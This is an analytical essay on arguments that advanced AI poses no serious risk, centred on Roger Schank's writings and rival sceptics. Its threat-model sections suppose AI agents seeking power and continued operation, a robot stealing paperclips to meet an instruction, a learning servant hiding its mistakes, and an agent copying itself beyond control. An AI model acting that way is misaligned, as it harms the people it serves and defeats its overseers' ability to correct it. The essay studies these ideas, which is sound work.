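# Arguments that advanced AI will not pose a serious risk to society in the coming decades

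## What the sceptics deny

Scepticism about AI risk is the view that advanced artificial intelligence is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the coming decades, or that the chance is too small to be worth acting on. Sceptics include computer scientists, linguists, psychologists and critics of the technology industry. They are responding to researchers and executives who think that AI systems may escape human control and could cause human extinction. In 2023 hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed an open letter that ranked extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, according to the magazine New Humanist. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Philip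 Ball, in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thought it odd that a junior employee's resignation caused such a panic, since others had made the same claims for years.

Sceptics reject these warnings on quite different grounds, and they do not all end up in the same place.

### Three conclusions

The most sweeping position is that AI poses no serious risk to society of any kind. Roger Schank (1946–2023), a founder of AI research on memory and language, took this position in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies* (2015), where he wrote that machines cannot think, have no needs and are nothing to fear.

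A second group doubts that AI will wipe out humanity or escape human control, but holds that it already does serious, more ordinary harm. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, list wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They regard extinction as an imagined danger that distracts regulators from the real ones. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). The technology critic Paris Marx similarly considers the environmental damage done by the companies the greater threat in *Big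 AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026).

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also belong to this second group, but for different reasons. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which brought great change while remaining under human direction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to worsen inequality, concentrate power, destroy jobs in particular occupations and help authoritarian governments, and they rank these dangers well above the catastrophic ones. Unlike Bender and Hanna, they do not deny that language models (the systems behind chatbots) understand or reason about anything. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but dispute the consequences others expect from this. If a future model were shown to reason, it would badly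 damage Bender and Hanna's case but have little effect on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their claim. They offer it as the median outcome, exclude military AI from the analysis, and say they do not know what comes after the period they describe.

The remaining position is that AI may be dangerous one day, but not for decades or even centuries. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy 2021), a survey of objections to the warnings, lists this under "Too Far". The argument is that if superintelligent machines are hundreds of years off, money spent today on making them safe is wasted. One popular version compares the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy 2023), repeats a standard reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas a large scientific effort to build more capable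 AI is already under way. On this view, a better analogy is a plan to send everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

That retort shows why someone might start safety work early, but not that the danger is near, which is the point in dispute. Still, the position of sceptics who argue only that the danger is distant is easily undermined. They may agree with the alarmed about everything except the date, and would have no objection left if the forecast changed. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, is close to this group but does not quite belong to it. In remarks in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do "anytime soon", but he finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible and disconcerting.

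### Tools, agents and loss of control

Much of the quarrel depends on a few words that people use loosely. A tool is a system that produces an output when asked and takes no further steps of its own. A basic satnav is a tool because it only displays a route to the address the driver enters, and the driver does the rest. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and adjusts them in response to what happens. Software that books a holiday is an agent if it searches for flights, finds that the cheap one has sold out, changes the dates and pays.

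Misalignment is a difference between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot that someone sends to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible", and that therefore ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Nobody intends any harm and, unlike in an ordinary accident, the robot has not malfunctioned. It follows the instruction literally, but the instruction left out most of what the person wanted.

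Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them. It can be minor, such as a runaway program that ruins one company's records. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a whole society or more, such as mass death or the collapse of basic institutions. Existential risk covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population but left the survivors able to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential, so a sceptic who rules out only extinction has not addressed disasters of that size.

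### The argument in five premises

Writers who fear loss of control do not all argue in the same way. The reconstruction below follows no single author, but it separates the claims on which sceptics and their opponents disagree:

1. AI systems that match or exceed people at planning and research arrive within decades.
2. Companies, governments or individuals deploy these systems as agents.
3. Some of the agents pursue goals that nobody intended, and seek power as a means to them.
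4. Those agents can gain enough power to do great damage.
5. People fail to stop or correct them in time.

If all five premises hold, the result is a loss of control that could be catastrophic, and possibly existential. Premise 3 combines misalignment with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

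Narayanan and Kapoor state the argument more simply, in two steps, in which growing capability leads to AI systems with growing power, and growing power leads to loss of control. They say that people who fear superintelligence see no hope of preventing the first step, and so focus on alignment, the attempt to make even a very powerful system act in human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead prevent the first step by not letting AI systems have that power. The five premises include distinctions that the two steps leave out. For example, whether anyone deploys a capable system as an agent (premise 2) is largely a matter of human choice, while the goals it ends up with (premise 3) may not be.

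The two surveys give an idea of how many objections people have raised. Yampolskiy sorts the ones he collects into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The table groups some of the objections by the premise they challenge.

| Premise | Objections in Yampolskiy's survey |
|---|---|
| 1. Arrival within decades | Superintelligence is impossible; it is too far off; no obvious path leads to it from current AI |
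| 2. Deployment as agents | AI can be just a tool |
| 3. Unintended goals and power-seeking | Drives for self-preservation and control do not appear unless programmers put them in; a system that capable would not make dumb mistakes |
| 4. Enough power to do great damage | AI has no body and so cannot hurt anyone; AI cannot generate novel plans |
| 5. Failure to stop or correct | People can always turn it off, or reprogram it; regulation will prevent problems |

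Several entries in the survey do not contradict any of the five claims. People who say "let the smarter beings win" may accept the whole argument and not mind the outcome. Others hold that climate change or social injustice should get money and attention first, which is compatible with quite a high estimate of the risk.

Critics of the sceptics wrote both surveys, and the framing reflects their view. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, likens denying AI risk to denying climate change. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which label each objection as mistaken before the reader has read it. The surveys are useful catalogues of objections but a poor guide to how strong the best version of each one is, and their replies are often only a sentence or two long.

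Because the argument needs all five premises, a sceptic has to refute only one. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that the failure of any one of them would prevent the apocalypse. Shermer's logic is correct, though Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call it incorrect because AI already does harm and even a benign machine is a disaster in the wrong hands. Both of those claims may be true, but they describe other ways for AI to do damage and don't make a false premise true.

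A better reply to Shermer is that some of the premises are harder to defeat than they look. Premise 3 requires only that *some* agents go wrong, so a sceptic who rejects it has to maintain that no sufficiently capable agent, from any developer in any country, will pursue power for an unintended goal during the whole period. Premise 2 has the same form, since widespread caution does not help much if one reckless firm is enough to make the premise true. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the difficulty when they consider whether an obscure company might lose control of an agent that then copies itself. They answer that several layers of protection, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would contain it, so on this point they rely on premises 4 and 5 being false.

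### Misuse

Loss of control is only one route to catastrophe. Another is misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Misuse requires only the first of the five premises to be true. It is possible even if AI systems are merely tools or are perfectly obedient, because the danger is that a system will do what a malicious user tells it to.

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. An attacker has an AI model gather personal details from social media and then write a persuasive message to an employee of a large company. Each task is innocent by itself, and the model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The attacker commits the crime by combining the results. Phishing does not cause mass death, but the same reasoning applies to someone who wants help with a biological weapon.

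The risk of misuse may not even depend on all of premise 1. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay sceptical of extinction by rogue AI, concedes that massive death from the misuse of AI well short of superintelligence is a real possibility. An argument that machines will never want anything, or that people will always be able to unplug them, therefore does not address this danger. This is a particular problem for Schank, who sets out to show that nobody need be frightened of anything AI researchers can produce, but whose reasons concern what machines would do of their own accord.

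Yampolskiy considers deliberate malice the strongest argument against the sceptics, and says that seemingly nothing could be done about a person who sets out to build a dangerous AI. This goes too far, because how much harm malice does depends on the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor point to filters that catch fraudulent email, screening of the purchases needed to make biological weapons, and AI that finds flaws in software before attackers do. Whether these defences would hold against much more capable systems is an open question, and sceptics still have to answer it even if they have settled the question of loss of control.

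### Doubt and disproof

A sceptic can defeat a premise by showing that it is false, or by showing only that nobody has given good enough reasons to believe it. The second approach is a fair answer to anyone who claims that catastrophe is certain or likely, but it does not by itself establish that the risk is very low, because a premise with weak support may still be true.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either going to hit or going to miss, and more measurements settled which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and more observation would probably not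 remove it.

The comparison is helpful, but it is less reassuring than the word "speculative" suggests. Astronomers took a 2 per cent chance seriously enough to keep measuring, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want governments to make reducing uncertainty a leading aim of policy. Their critics at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it lower priority. The objection has some force, because the astronomers' confidence came from later measurements, and the corresponding research on AI would have to be done before anyone could be similarly reassured.

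Doubters can also be asked to prove too much. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy suggest asking them to prove that superintelligence could never arise. Hardly anyone could prove that about any technology, and a doubter's failure to do so would show only that superintelligence is possible. But Premise 1 is that systems at least as good as people at planning and research will arrive within decades, so it needs evidence about when they will arrive.

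## Roger Schank's case against fearing AI

Schank spent much of his career trying to get computers to understand stories. After a doctorate in linguistics, he taught at Stanford and then at Yale, where he chaired the computer science department. In 1989 he founded the Institute for the Learning Sciences at Northwestern University, which built educational software. In a note preceding Schank's *Information Is Surprises* (1996), Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, credits him with many important ideas about how the mind might represent knowledge. Schank's work on story understanding gave him a high standard for what counts as machine intelligence, which shaped his later writing about the dangers of AI.

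### Scripts and reminding

Schank's early work was about meaning. The leading school of linguistics, Noam Chomsky's, studied syntax, the rules for arranging words, and Schank thought this left out most of what people do when they understand a sentence. In his example, a listener takes "John likes books" to mean that John likes to read, supplying from memory the reading that the sentence doesn't mention. His 1969 theory of conceptual dependency represented a sentence by the objects and actions it describes, so two sentences that expressed the same meaning in different words had the same representation.

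A script applies the same idea to a familiar series of events. People who have eaten in restaurants expect to sit down, order, eat and pay, in that order. If a story says only that a man ordered the fish and left a large tip, readers assume that he ate the fish and enjoyed it, and a program with the script can do the same. A colleague's obituary of Schank on the blog Learnlets traces the idea to a restaurant, Legal Seafoods, where customers at the time paid before the food came. This surprised Schank, who realised that he must have expected events to happen in a fixed order. He came to think that scripts are most interesting when they fail, because a customer whose waiter does not bring the food has to work out why, and learns something.

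Schank's work on memory began with another small incident. He complained to a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak, and the friend said it reminded him of a time in England, thirty years earlier, when he could not get his hair cut as short as he wanted. The stories have little in common except that someone who had agreed to perform a service did not do it the way the customer wanted. Schank concluded that people file their experiences under abstract labels like this, which he called indices, and that a new experience brings back an old one with the same label. He held that people learn by comparing the two, and he called this process case-based reasoning. The friend might decide, for instance, that people often hold back because a request seems too extreme. Schank's wife did in fact overcook the steak because she thought he wanted it too rare.

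His students turned parts of the theory into programs, which he described in *Where's the AI?* (1991). SAM, from 1976, could summarise, translate and answer questions about newspaper stories, but it was slow and could handle only a few stories on a few subjects. FRUMP, from 1978, was much faster because it looked only for the gist. It covered about fifty subjects and succeeded on roughly three-quarters of the stories within them. A branch of the US Defense Department wanted to use it, so Schank hired people to add more knowledge, but after a year FRUMP was only slightly more reliable. A later program, ATRANS, read the messages that banks send to transfer money abroad, and worked well enough for banks to adopt it. It took about thirty person-years beyond the work on SAM and FRUMP, much of it on details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

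### A standard for intelligence

Visitors to Schank's institute kept looking at its software and asking where the AI was. Schank answered that people meant four things by the term. Some meant a "magic bullet", a technique that would make a machine intelligent without anyone supplying it with knowledge. Businesses often meant an inference engine, the part of an "expert system" that applies rules taken from interviews with specialists. Others called a program AI if it did something no machine had done before, and stopped calling it AI once they were used to it. Schank himself took AI to mean a machine that learns. In his view, a system that does not change with experience is not intelligent, however useful it is. He admitted that by this definition "no one has actually done any AI at all".

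He also cared how a program did its task, and counted it as AI if its method was likely to "scale up" from a small problem to the larger one behind it. When he came to Yale in 1974, a colleague there had written a program that recognised the spoken numbers from one to ten by comparing each sound with ten stored samples and choosing the closest. Schank decided that this was not AI, because the same method would need hundreds of thousands of samples to recognise any word in English, and the colleague had not thought about any words beyond his ten.

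By 1991 he was less comfortable with this account. Computers had improved so much that he could now imagine a program that stored every English word and compared them one by one. He declined to say whether it would be AI, and remarked that "when the size gets big enough, this all ceases to matter". He also allowed that an AI program might rest on an algorithm likely to scale up, instead of on a theory. This was a large concession from someone who wanted AI to explain the mind. He did not repeat it in his later writing, where he dismissed fast statistical computing without asking how far it might scale.

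However, Schank still maintained in the mid-1990s that there are no shortcuts to intelligence. He argued that a machine would have to learn about the world as a child does, slowly and with effort, relating each new piece of information to those it already had. It might learn for itself, but then it would have to read the New York Times every day, ask questions and have conversations. The developers of language models later found something closer to a shortcut than he expected when they trained models on enormous collections of text, without having to organize each fact by hand.

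### From a forecast to a burial

In the 1970s and 1980s Schank told reporters that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime. He admitted in *AI?* (2008) that this had seemed a safe answer because no one could ever tell him he was wrong. By then he no longer believed it, partly because he was much older and the field had barely advanced. He also argued that people do not know how they do what they do. They speak correctly without being able to explain how, and they make decisions first and find reasons afterwards, so a programmer who asks them for their rules will get an inaccurate account. Expert systems showed the problem, because they got slower with every rule that engineers added, whereas human experts get faster as they learn more.

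Schank now wrote that AI "in the traditional sense" would not happen in his lifetime or his grandson's. He expected "Specialized Intelligences" instead. One would know every shipping accident and why it happened, another would have the right story for a salesman about to call on a customer, and a third would remind presidents of every foreign policy decision the government had made. All three are tools rather than agents. Schank did not rule out that a new kind of machine intelligence would one day be smarter than people, but he thought it was a very long way off.

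Six years later, the website Edge asked its contributors which scientific ideas were ready for retirement, and Schank chose his own field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he declared AI dead and proposed to rename it "the attempt to get computers to do really cool stuff". He argued that a chess computer is not thinking, and that it never plays badly because it drank too much the night before. He had just served as a judge for the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges converse with people and computers and try to tell which is which, and had needed about thirty seconds to tell them apart. He was writing a program to hold conversations about medical issues, and said that it was not intelligent either, because it had no idea what it was saying. He also wrote that it "really isn't possible" for a computer to start out knowing nothing and improve by dealing with people, as children do.

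In 2015 he was more hopeful. He told the interviewer Daniel Faggella, in *The Call for a Storytelling Computer* (2015), that an intelligent teacher able to hold a conversation and help people in trouble could exist in ten or twenty years "if the money is there". In a second interview, *Why Tech Giants Are Not Pursuing "Intelligent" AI* (Faggella 2015), he said that Google and similar companies did not build machines that learn as people do because advertising and self-driving cars paid better. Nobody will have to worry about a machine that grows wiser through experience if building one is impossible, but if it is only expensive, the worry is put off only until some company or government decides to pay for it.

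### The argument of 2015

*Machines That Think Are In The Movies* was another reply to a question from Edge, this time about machines that think. It is short and full of jokes, and Schank did not lay it out as a formal argument, but it contains one:

1. AI researchers can copy the way people think, or they can use fast, statistics-based computing.
2. A system of the statistical kind does not understand what it is doing, so it is not frightening.
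3. Very few people are trying to copy human thought, and they know too little about the mind to succeed any time soon.
4. If someone did build an intelligent robot, people would want it as a household servant, and nobody would have a reason to give a servant the ability to organise with other servants.
5. Human servants can be troublesome because they have human needs, and computers have no such needs.
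6. So AI researchers can produce nothing that anyone should fear, and there is nothing to regulate.

The first step in Schank's argument relies on the history of computer chess. According to Schank, early chess programs tried to "out compute" their opponents, and when this failed, researchers began to study expert players and imitate them. He noted that out-computing had since come back into fashion, but not that it had worked. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which searched vast numbers of positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Schank could fairly reply that Deep Blue still did not know what chess was. But a method that he thought could not lead to understanding had beaten the best human at a task that people had long thought required it.

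Step 3 relies on his knowledge of the field. He blamed the excessive promises of the expert-systems boom for the collapse of funding for AI that copies people, and he thought researchers knew a little about how language and learning work but much less about consciousness or how people retrieve memories. His own project at the time shows how limited AI still was. He and his colleagues had filmed thousands of stories from experts in defence, medicine, drug research and programming so that a computer could offer the right one at the right moment, as a good friend would. People had to watch each story and label its points, goals and problems, and the computer then matched the labels. Schank was happy to call this AI and believed it copied how human memory works, but he did not think the program knew what it was saying.

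The household robot in step 4, which cooks, finds its way around and learns from its mistakes, is an agent, and Schank said that everyone would want one. He therefore expected the difficulty of engineering such machines, rather than human caution, to keep them out of people's homes, since a useful servant was "way beyond anything we can do". He also spoke only of the *first* uses of an intelligent machine. The first buyers may well want help with cooking, but armies, banks and criminals would soon find other uses.

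### Watson and the missing leg

Schank's main evidence for step 2 was Watson, the IBM program that played the American quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 against former champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Contestants hear a clue and must phrase their response as a question. One clue concerned the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won gold on the parallel bars in 1904. Eyser had lost a leg and competed on a wooden one.

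As Schank told it, a human opponent answered that Eyser was missing an arm, and Watson then said "What is a leg?", which was wrong because it didn't say the leg was missing. Schank concluded that Watson knew the names of body parts but did not know what an oddity was, and would not have found a one-legged gymnast strange. He thought "the people would have done fine" if the clue had asked what was weird about Eyser. He added that Watson depended on Google and that any contestant who could use Google would beat it.

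Much of this is accurate. Watson did say "leg", and IBM's lead researcher, David Ferrucci, explained the mistake much as Schank does. Ferrucci said after the game that Watson probably did not understand the word "oddity" and would not know that a missing leg is odder than anything else, according to eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* (2011). Another mistake in the same round supports Schank's case even better. Jennings guessed the 1920s for a clue about Oreo cookies, and the host told him he was wrong. Watson then gave the same answer because it could not take other players' answers into account.

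Henry Lieberman, an AI researcher at MIT, thought the Eyser mistake might be more than a simple bug. In *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (2011), he pointed out that a collection of text includes some sentences because they are true and others because the writer found the fact unusual enough to mention. Watson could not tell the two apart. A reader needs to know what is normal to notice that something is odd, and people seldom write down what is normal.

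Other details of Schank's account are wrong. Jennings said that Eyser was missing a hand, not an arm. More importantly, Watson did not use Google. Lieberman noted that the rules kept it off the web during the game, so it relied on about 200 million pages of text that IBM had stored in advance, including all of Wikipedia. Lieberman also suggested that viewers type the clues into Google, but he drew a different lesson. The search usually finds a page containing the answer, and a person then has to pick the answer out, which is the hard part. Watson had to do that part itself. A contestant with Google would use his own understanding to read the results, so we can't learn much from the comparison about how well Watson did without understanding text.

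None of the human contestants got the clue right either, eWeek reported. The fan site The Jeopardy! Fan called the clue weird and said it was no surprise that it stumped everyone. The phrase "anatomical oddity" called for something unusual about Eyser's body. Jennings understood this but did not know which part was missing. Watson identified the right limb but did not understand that the answer had to say what was unusual about it.

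That contrast supports Schank's distinction between understanding and searching, but not his conclusion. Watson was tied with Rutter at $5,000 after the first round and finished the match with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins 'Jeopardy!' finale; Ken Jennings welcomes 'our new computer overlords'* (2011). Schank mentioned one clue that Watson lost but not that it won the match. A program that did not understand what it was doing had beaten two of the best human players at a game about general knowledge and wordplay.

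Schank repeated the complaint in 2016 on his blog, Education Outrage, where he wrote that Watson had no knowledge representation and merely matched words and phrases. IBM's description of the original system lists knowledge representation among its methods, along with more than a hundred techniques for analysing language and for proposing and scoring answers. These methods may not have amounted to knowledge in Schank's sense, which required something closer to the labels on his stories, but they went well beyond the keyword search he described in 2015.

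### What the argument takes for granted

Three assumptions hold the argument together, and Schank did not state any of them in the 2015 essay.

Schank assumed that only a machine that understands can be dangerous. Out-computing, he wrote, "is not frightening because the computer really has no idea what it is doing". This reasoning needs some defence, since most machines that kill people don't understand what they are doing either. His medical program is a difficult case for his argument. By his own account, it would talk to people about their health without knowing what it was saying, and such a program could easily give someone fatal advice. A sceptic about AI risk may answer that this would be an accident, not a takeover. But Schank also said that the idea of regulating these machines was silly, and most safety regulation is meant to prevent accidents.

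Like Schank, Mark Bishop, a British professor of computing, maintained that computers lack understanding and consciousness, but he still thought them dangerous, as The Independent reported in *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*. He was particularly worried that autonomous weapons might escalate a conflict disastrously because they are nothing like human intelligence.

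Schank also assumed that a machine has only the abilities its designers intend it to have. This is why he dismissed the robots' trade union, saying there would be no reason to build such a capability into a servant. His earlier work gave him good grounds for the assumption. In 1991 he described the magic-bullet theory, which held that intelligence would emerge "as a byproduct of unanticipated connections that the machine makes". Years of typing knowledge into FRUMP and ATRANS had taught him otherwise, because programs of that kind have only the abilities people put into them.

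Schank's imaginary servant, however, has to learn from its mistakes, and a machine that learns will do some things that nobody programmed into it. A robot that learns from complaints about overcooked food may become a better cook, but it may also learn to throw the burnt dinner away before anyone sees it. Schank needed to explain why a learning servant would pick up only the habits its owners want, and his remark about having "no reason" to build in the others does not explain this.

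Schank's remaining assumption is that machines do harm only if they want something for themselves. He observed that human servants are sometimes annoying because they have human needs. A robot that never gets tired or jealous has none of these reasons to rebel. But Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip-stealing robot has no needs either, and it steals because of how it carries out an instruction. To rule out this kind of harm, Schank would have had to show that machines without needs do not pursue goals, or that they pursue only the goals people intended, and his essay does not attempt either.

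### A machine with goals of its own

Schank's other writings make the claim about needs harder to defend. In 2008, he wrote that a truly intelligent machine would have to dream, have intuitions that proved to be good insights, and have "a set of driving goals" that made it see the world differently from an entity with other goals. It would also need a personality, and "not one that was artificially installed". In 2014, he wrote that he had fed his children food, not knowledge, because they asked their own questions and had their own deeply felt wants, which they showed from early on. He thought the lack of such questions and wants was a large part of why computers were not intelligent.

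On Schank's account, computers have no needs because they are not intelligent, and one that became intelligent would have goals that no designer had chosen. His reason for thinking machines safe would therefore not apply to a machine that met his standard of intelligence. Such goals would also contradict the assumption that abilities and motives appear only when someone builds them in.

A defender of Schank could distinguish goals from needs. A robot might have the goal of running a household well but no need for food, rest or respect, and so no cause to resent its owners. The distinction is reasonable, and nothing Schank wrote in 2008 implies that the machine's goals would be hostile. But he said that its goals would be its own, and compared the differences among such minds to differences in personality. If the designers do not install the personality, they cannot promise that it will be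 pleasant to live with.

The contradiction is less serious if Schank meant only that such a machine is far away, and that the machines people can build in the meantime understand nothing and are harmless. But then the claim about needs adds very little to his argument, because it describes machines he already thought harmless for another reason and is false of the one kind he agreed would be intelligent. His case then depends on a forecast and on the assumption that a machine without understanding cannot do serious damage.

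A post from July 2016 fits this reading. On Education Outrage Schank asked readers how many windows there were in the home they lived in at the age of ten. People answer by taking an imaginary walk through the house, he explained, and there is nothing to look up. He asked what they ate at their thirteenth birthday party, which most will have forgotten, because human memory keeps what is important and lets go of the rest. "Importance", he wrote, implies having goals. He added emotion, imagination and the ability to learn from an argument to the list of things that an intelligent machine would need, and commented that no one can expect an AI to take over the world if it isn't intelligent. (He later made a test out of ten such questions, which Top Trends reposted in *Addressing the AI Hype*.)

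The post ends strangely. "Stop worrying about current AI programs", Schank wrote. "Or, start worrying about them", because they were not doing any of the things he had listed. He was most likely joking about how stupid the programs were, though he did take stupidity seriously. In *Worrying About Stupid* (2013), his answer to Edge's question about what people should be worried about, he complained of members of Congress who could not make a reasoned argument and customer service staff who could only read from a script. If he meant "start worrying" literally, he was conceding that a program might be worrying precisely because it lacks human judgement, as Bishop thought.

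### Hawking and ChatGPT

In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (World Economic Forum, 2014). He said that once people developed it, it would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. In an essay on thinking machines published the following year, Schank blamed the media and the movies for the public's fear. The essay does not name Hawking or discuss machines that improve themselves.

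Schank and Hawking disagree less than their tone suggests. Hawking made a conditional claim about what would happen if people built full artificial intelligence, while Schank's best arguments concern whether they will build it. Schank's 2016 comment that an AI cannot take over the world unless it is intelligent is compatible with Hawking's warning. Schank also said that an intelligent machine would be a servant and would have no needs, but this does not answer Hawking's point, because a machine that keeps redesigning itself may not keep the character its makers gave it.

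Schank died in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had argued that Watson could not say why a disabled person would compete in the Olympics, or even understand the question, and he considered this a decisive objection to it. Chatbots now answer that question sensibly. Under his definition of intelligence, he could still reject them, because he could ask how they produce the answer, and because an ordinary conversation does not change the underlying model the way an experience changes a person. But he could have raised these objections no matter how capable machines became.

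## Whether a machine must understand to be dangerous

Schank claimed that a computer has no idea what it is doing, and concluded directly that nobody need fear it. Other sceptics make the same inference, but between them they use "think", "understand" and "intelligence" to mean at least four different things. People usually have all four together, while machines often have some without the others.

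A tourist in Rome who has memorised one Italian sentence can order a coffee as smoothly as a local. This is performance, meaning success at a particular task. If the waiter answers that the machine is broken and offers tea, the tourist is lost, because he lacks general competence, the ability to handle a range of related tasks, including new ones. Understanding is harder to define, but it includes knowing what the words refer to. Conscious experience is a separate property, which a system has if, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it is like" to be that system. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a system could in principle work out what other people believe without experiencing anything, while most animals are bad at this but plausibly feel pleasure and pain.

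### What each sceptic denies

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, distinguishes performance from competence in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015). When people see a machine do one thing well, he argues, they assume it can do everything else that a person with that skill could do. A strong human chess player can usually explain why a move is good and teach it to someone. The chess programs of the time could beat anyone but couldn't explain or teach their moves. Brooks's other example is a program that labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. The program could locate the baby only roughly, and it might have given the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

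Standard vision systems can now outline each object in a photograph, so that gap has closed, but the warning about performance is still good. Brooks's argument doesn't support his further conclusion that fears of runaway AI are "not even remotely well grounded". In the same essay, he admitted that nobody knew how hard the remaining research would be, and that many researchers had wrongly thought the algorithm behind deep learning had no future.

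In the three-sentence *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, the psychologist Arnold Trehub (2015) held that machines cannot think because they have no point of view, meaning a perspective of their own on the things their symbols refer to. On this view, the people who read the output supply the referents, so the word "rain" on a weather computer's screen is about rain only because a forecaster reads it that way. Trehub gave no reason why a machine could never acquire a point of view, and he did not mention danger.

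The best-known argument of this kind is John Searle's Chinese room, which he presented in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) as a reply to Schank. Schank's programs at Yale answered questions about restaurant stories, such as whether a man who stormed out when his hamburger came burnt had eaten it. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to those that come in. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it does not understand the stories either. Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The critics can say that the man's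 head now contains two systems, one of which does understand Chinese, and philosophers still disagree about this.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) apply a similar idea to language models. They argue that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms. They call such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They deny that anything it writes rests on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind. Readers find the text coherent, they argue, because they are used to treating language as someone's attempt to tell them something.

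| Author | Performance | General competence | Understanding | Conscious experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Accepts it | Denies it for current machines and those of the next few decades | Denies it for chess programs | Does not discuss it |
| Trehub | Accepts that machines are very useful | Does not discuss it | Denies it for all machines | Implies that only the human observers have it |
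| Searle | Accepts it, even if perfect | Accepts it in conversation, for the sake of argument | Denies that running a program is enough for it | Denies the same in later work |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | Accept high test scores | Doubt it, because models exploit accidental cues in the tests | Deny it for language models | Do not discuss it |

Brooks argues that people should not fear a takeover because machines do not understand, and in 2014 Searle drew a similar conclusion from his view that computers are not conscious. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a machine is dangerous when it writes well but understands nothing. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning", into "attack them" in Hebrew. The translation was fluent, and a clumsier one might have led the police to doubt it.

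### Damage without a mind

A chess engine can beat a champion without knowing what chess is. Alan Turing made the point in 1948 with what he called a paper machine, a set of written instructions for choosing moves. A person who had never heard of chess could follow the instructions and, if they were good enough, win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the paper machine among the forerunners of Searle's room.

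Chess programs are harmless, but other programs that understand nothing have caused damage that nobody intended. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It did so far more often than he had planned, and brought thousands of machines to a standstill. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

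The claim that a machine without understanding cannot be dangerous is therefore false as it stands. A sceptic can still argue more narrowly that such a machine will never take over. Morris's program, for example, did not change its methods when engineers began removing it, and Knight's software did nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Searle defended a version of this narrower claim in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, a 2014 review in The New York Review of Books of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI. Searle wrote that if people fear a superintelligence will destroy them out of malice, the malice has to be real, and that it cannot be real without consciousness. He allowed that a conscious programmer could build robots that kill every human in sight, and denied only that machines would set out to do it on their own.

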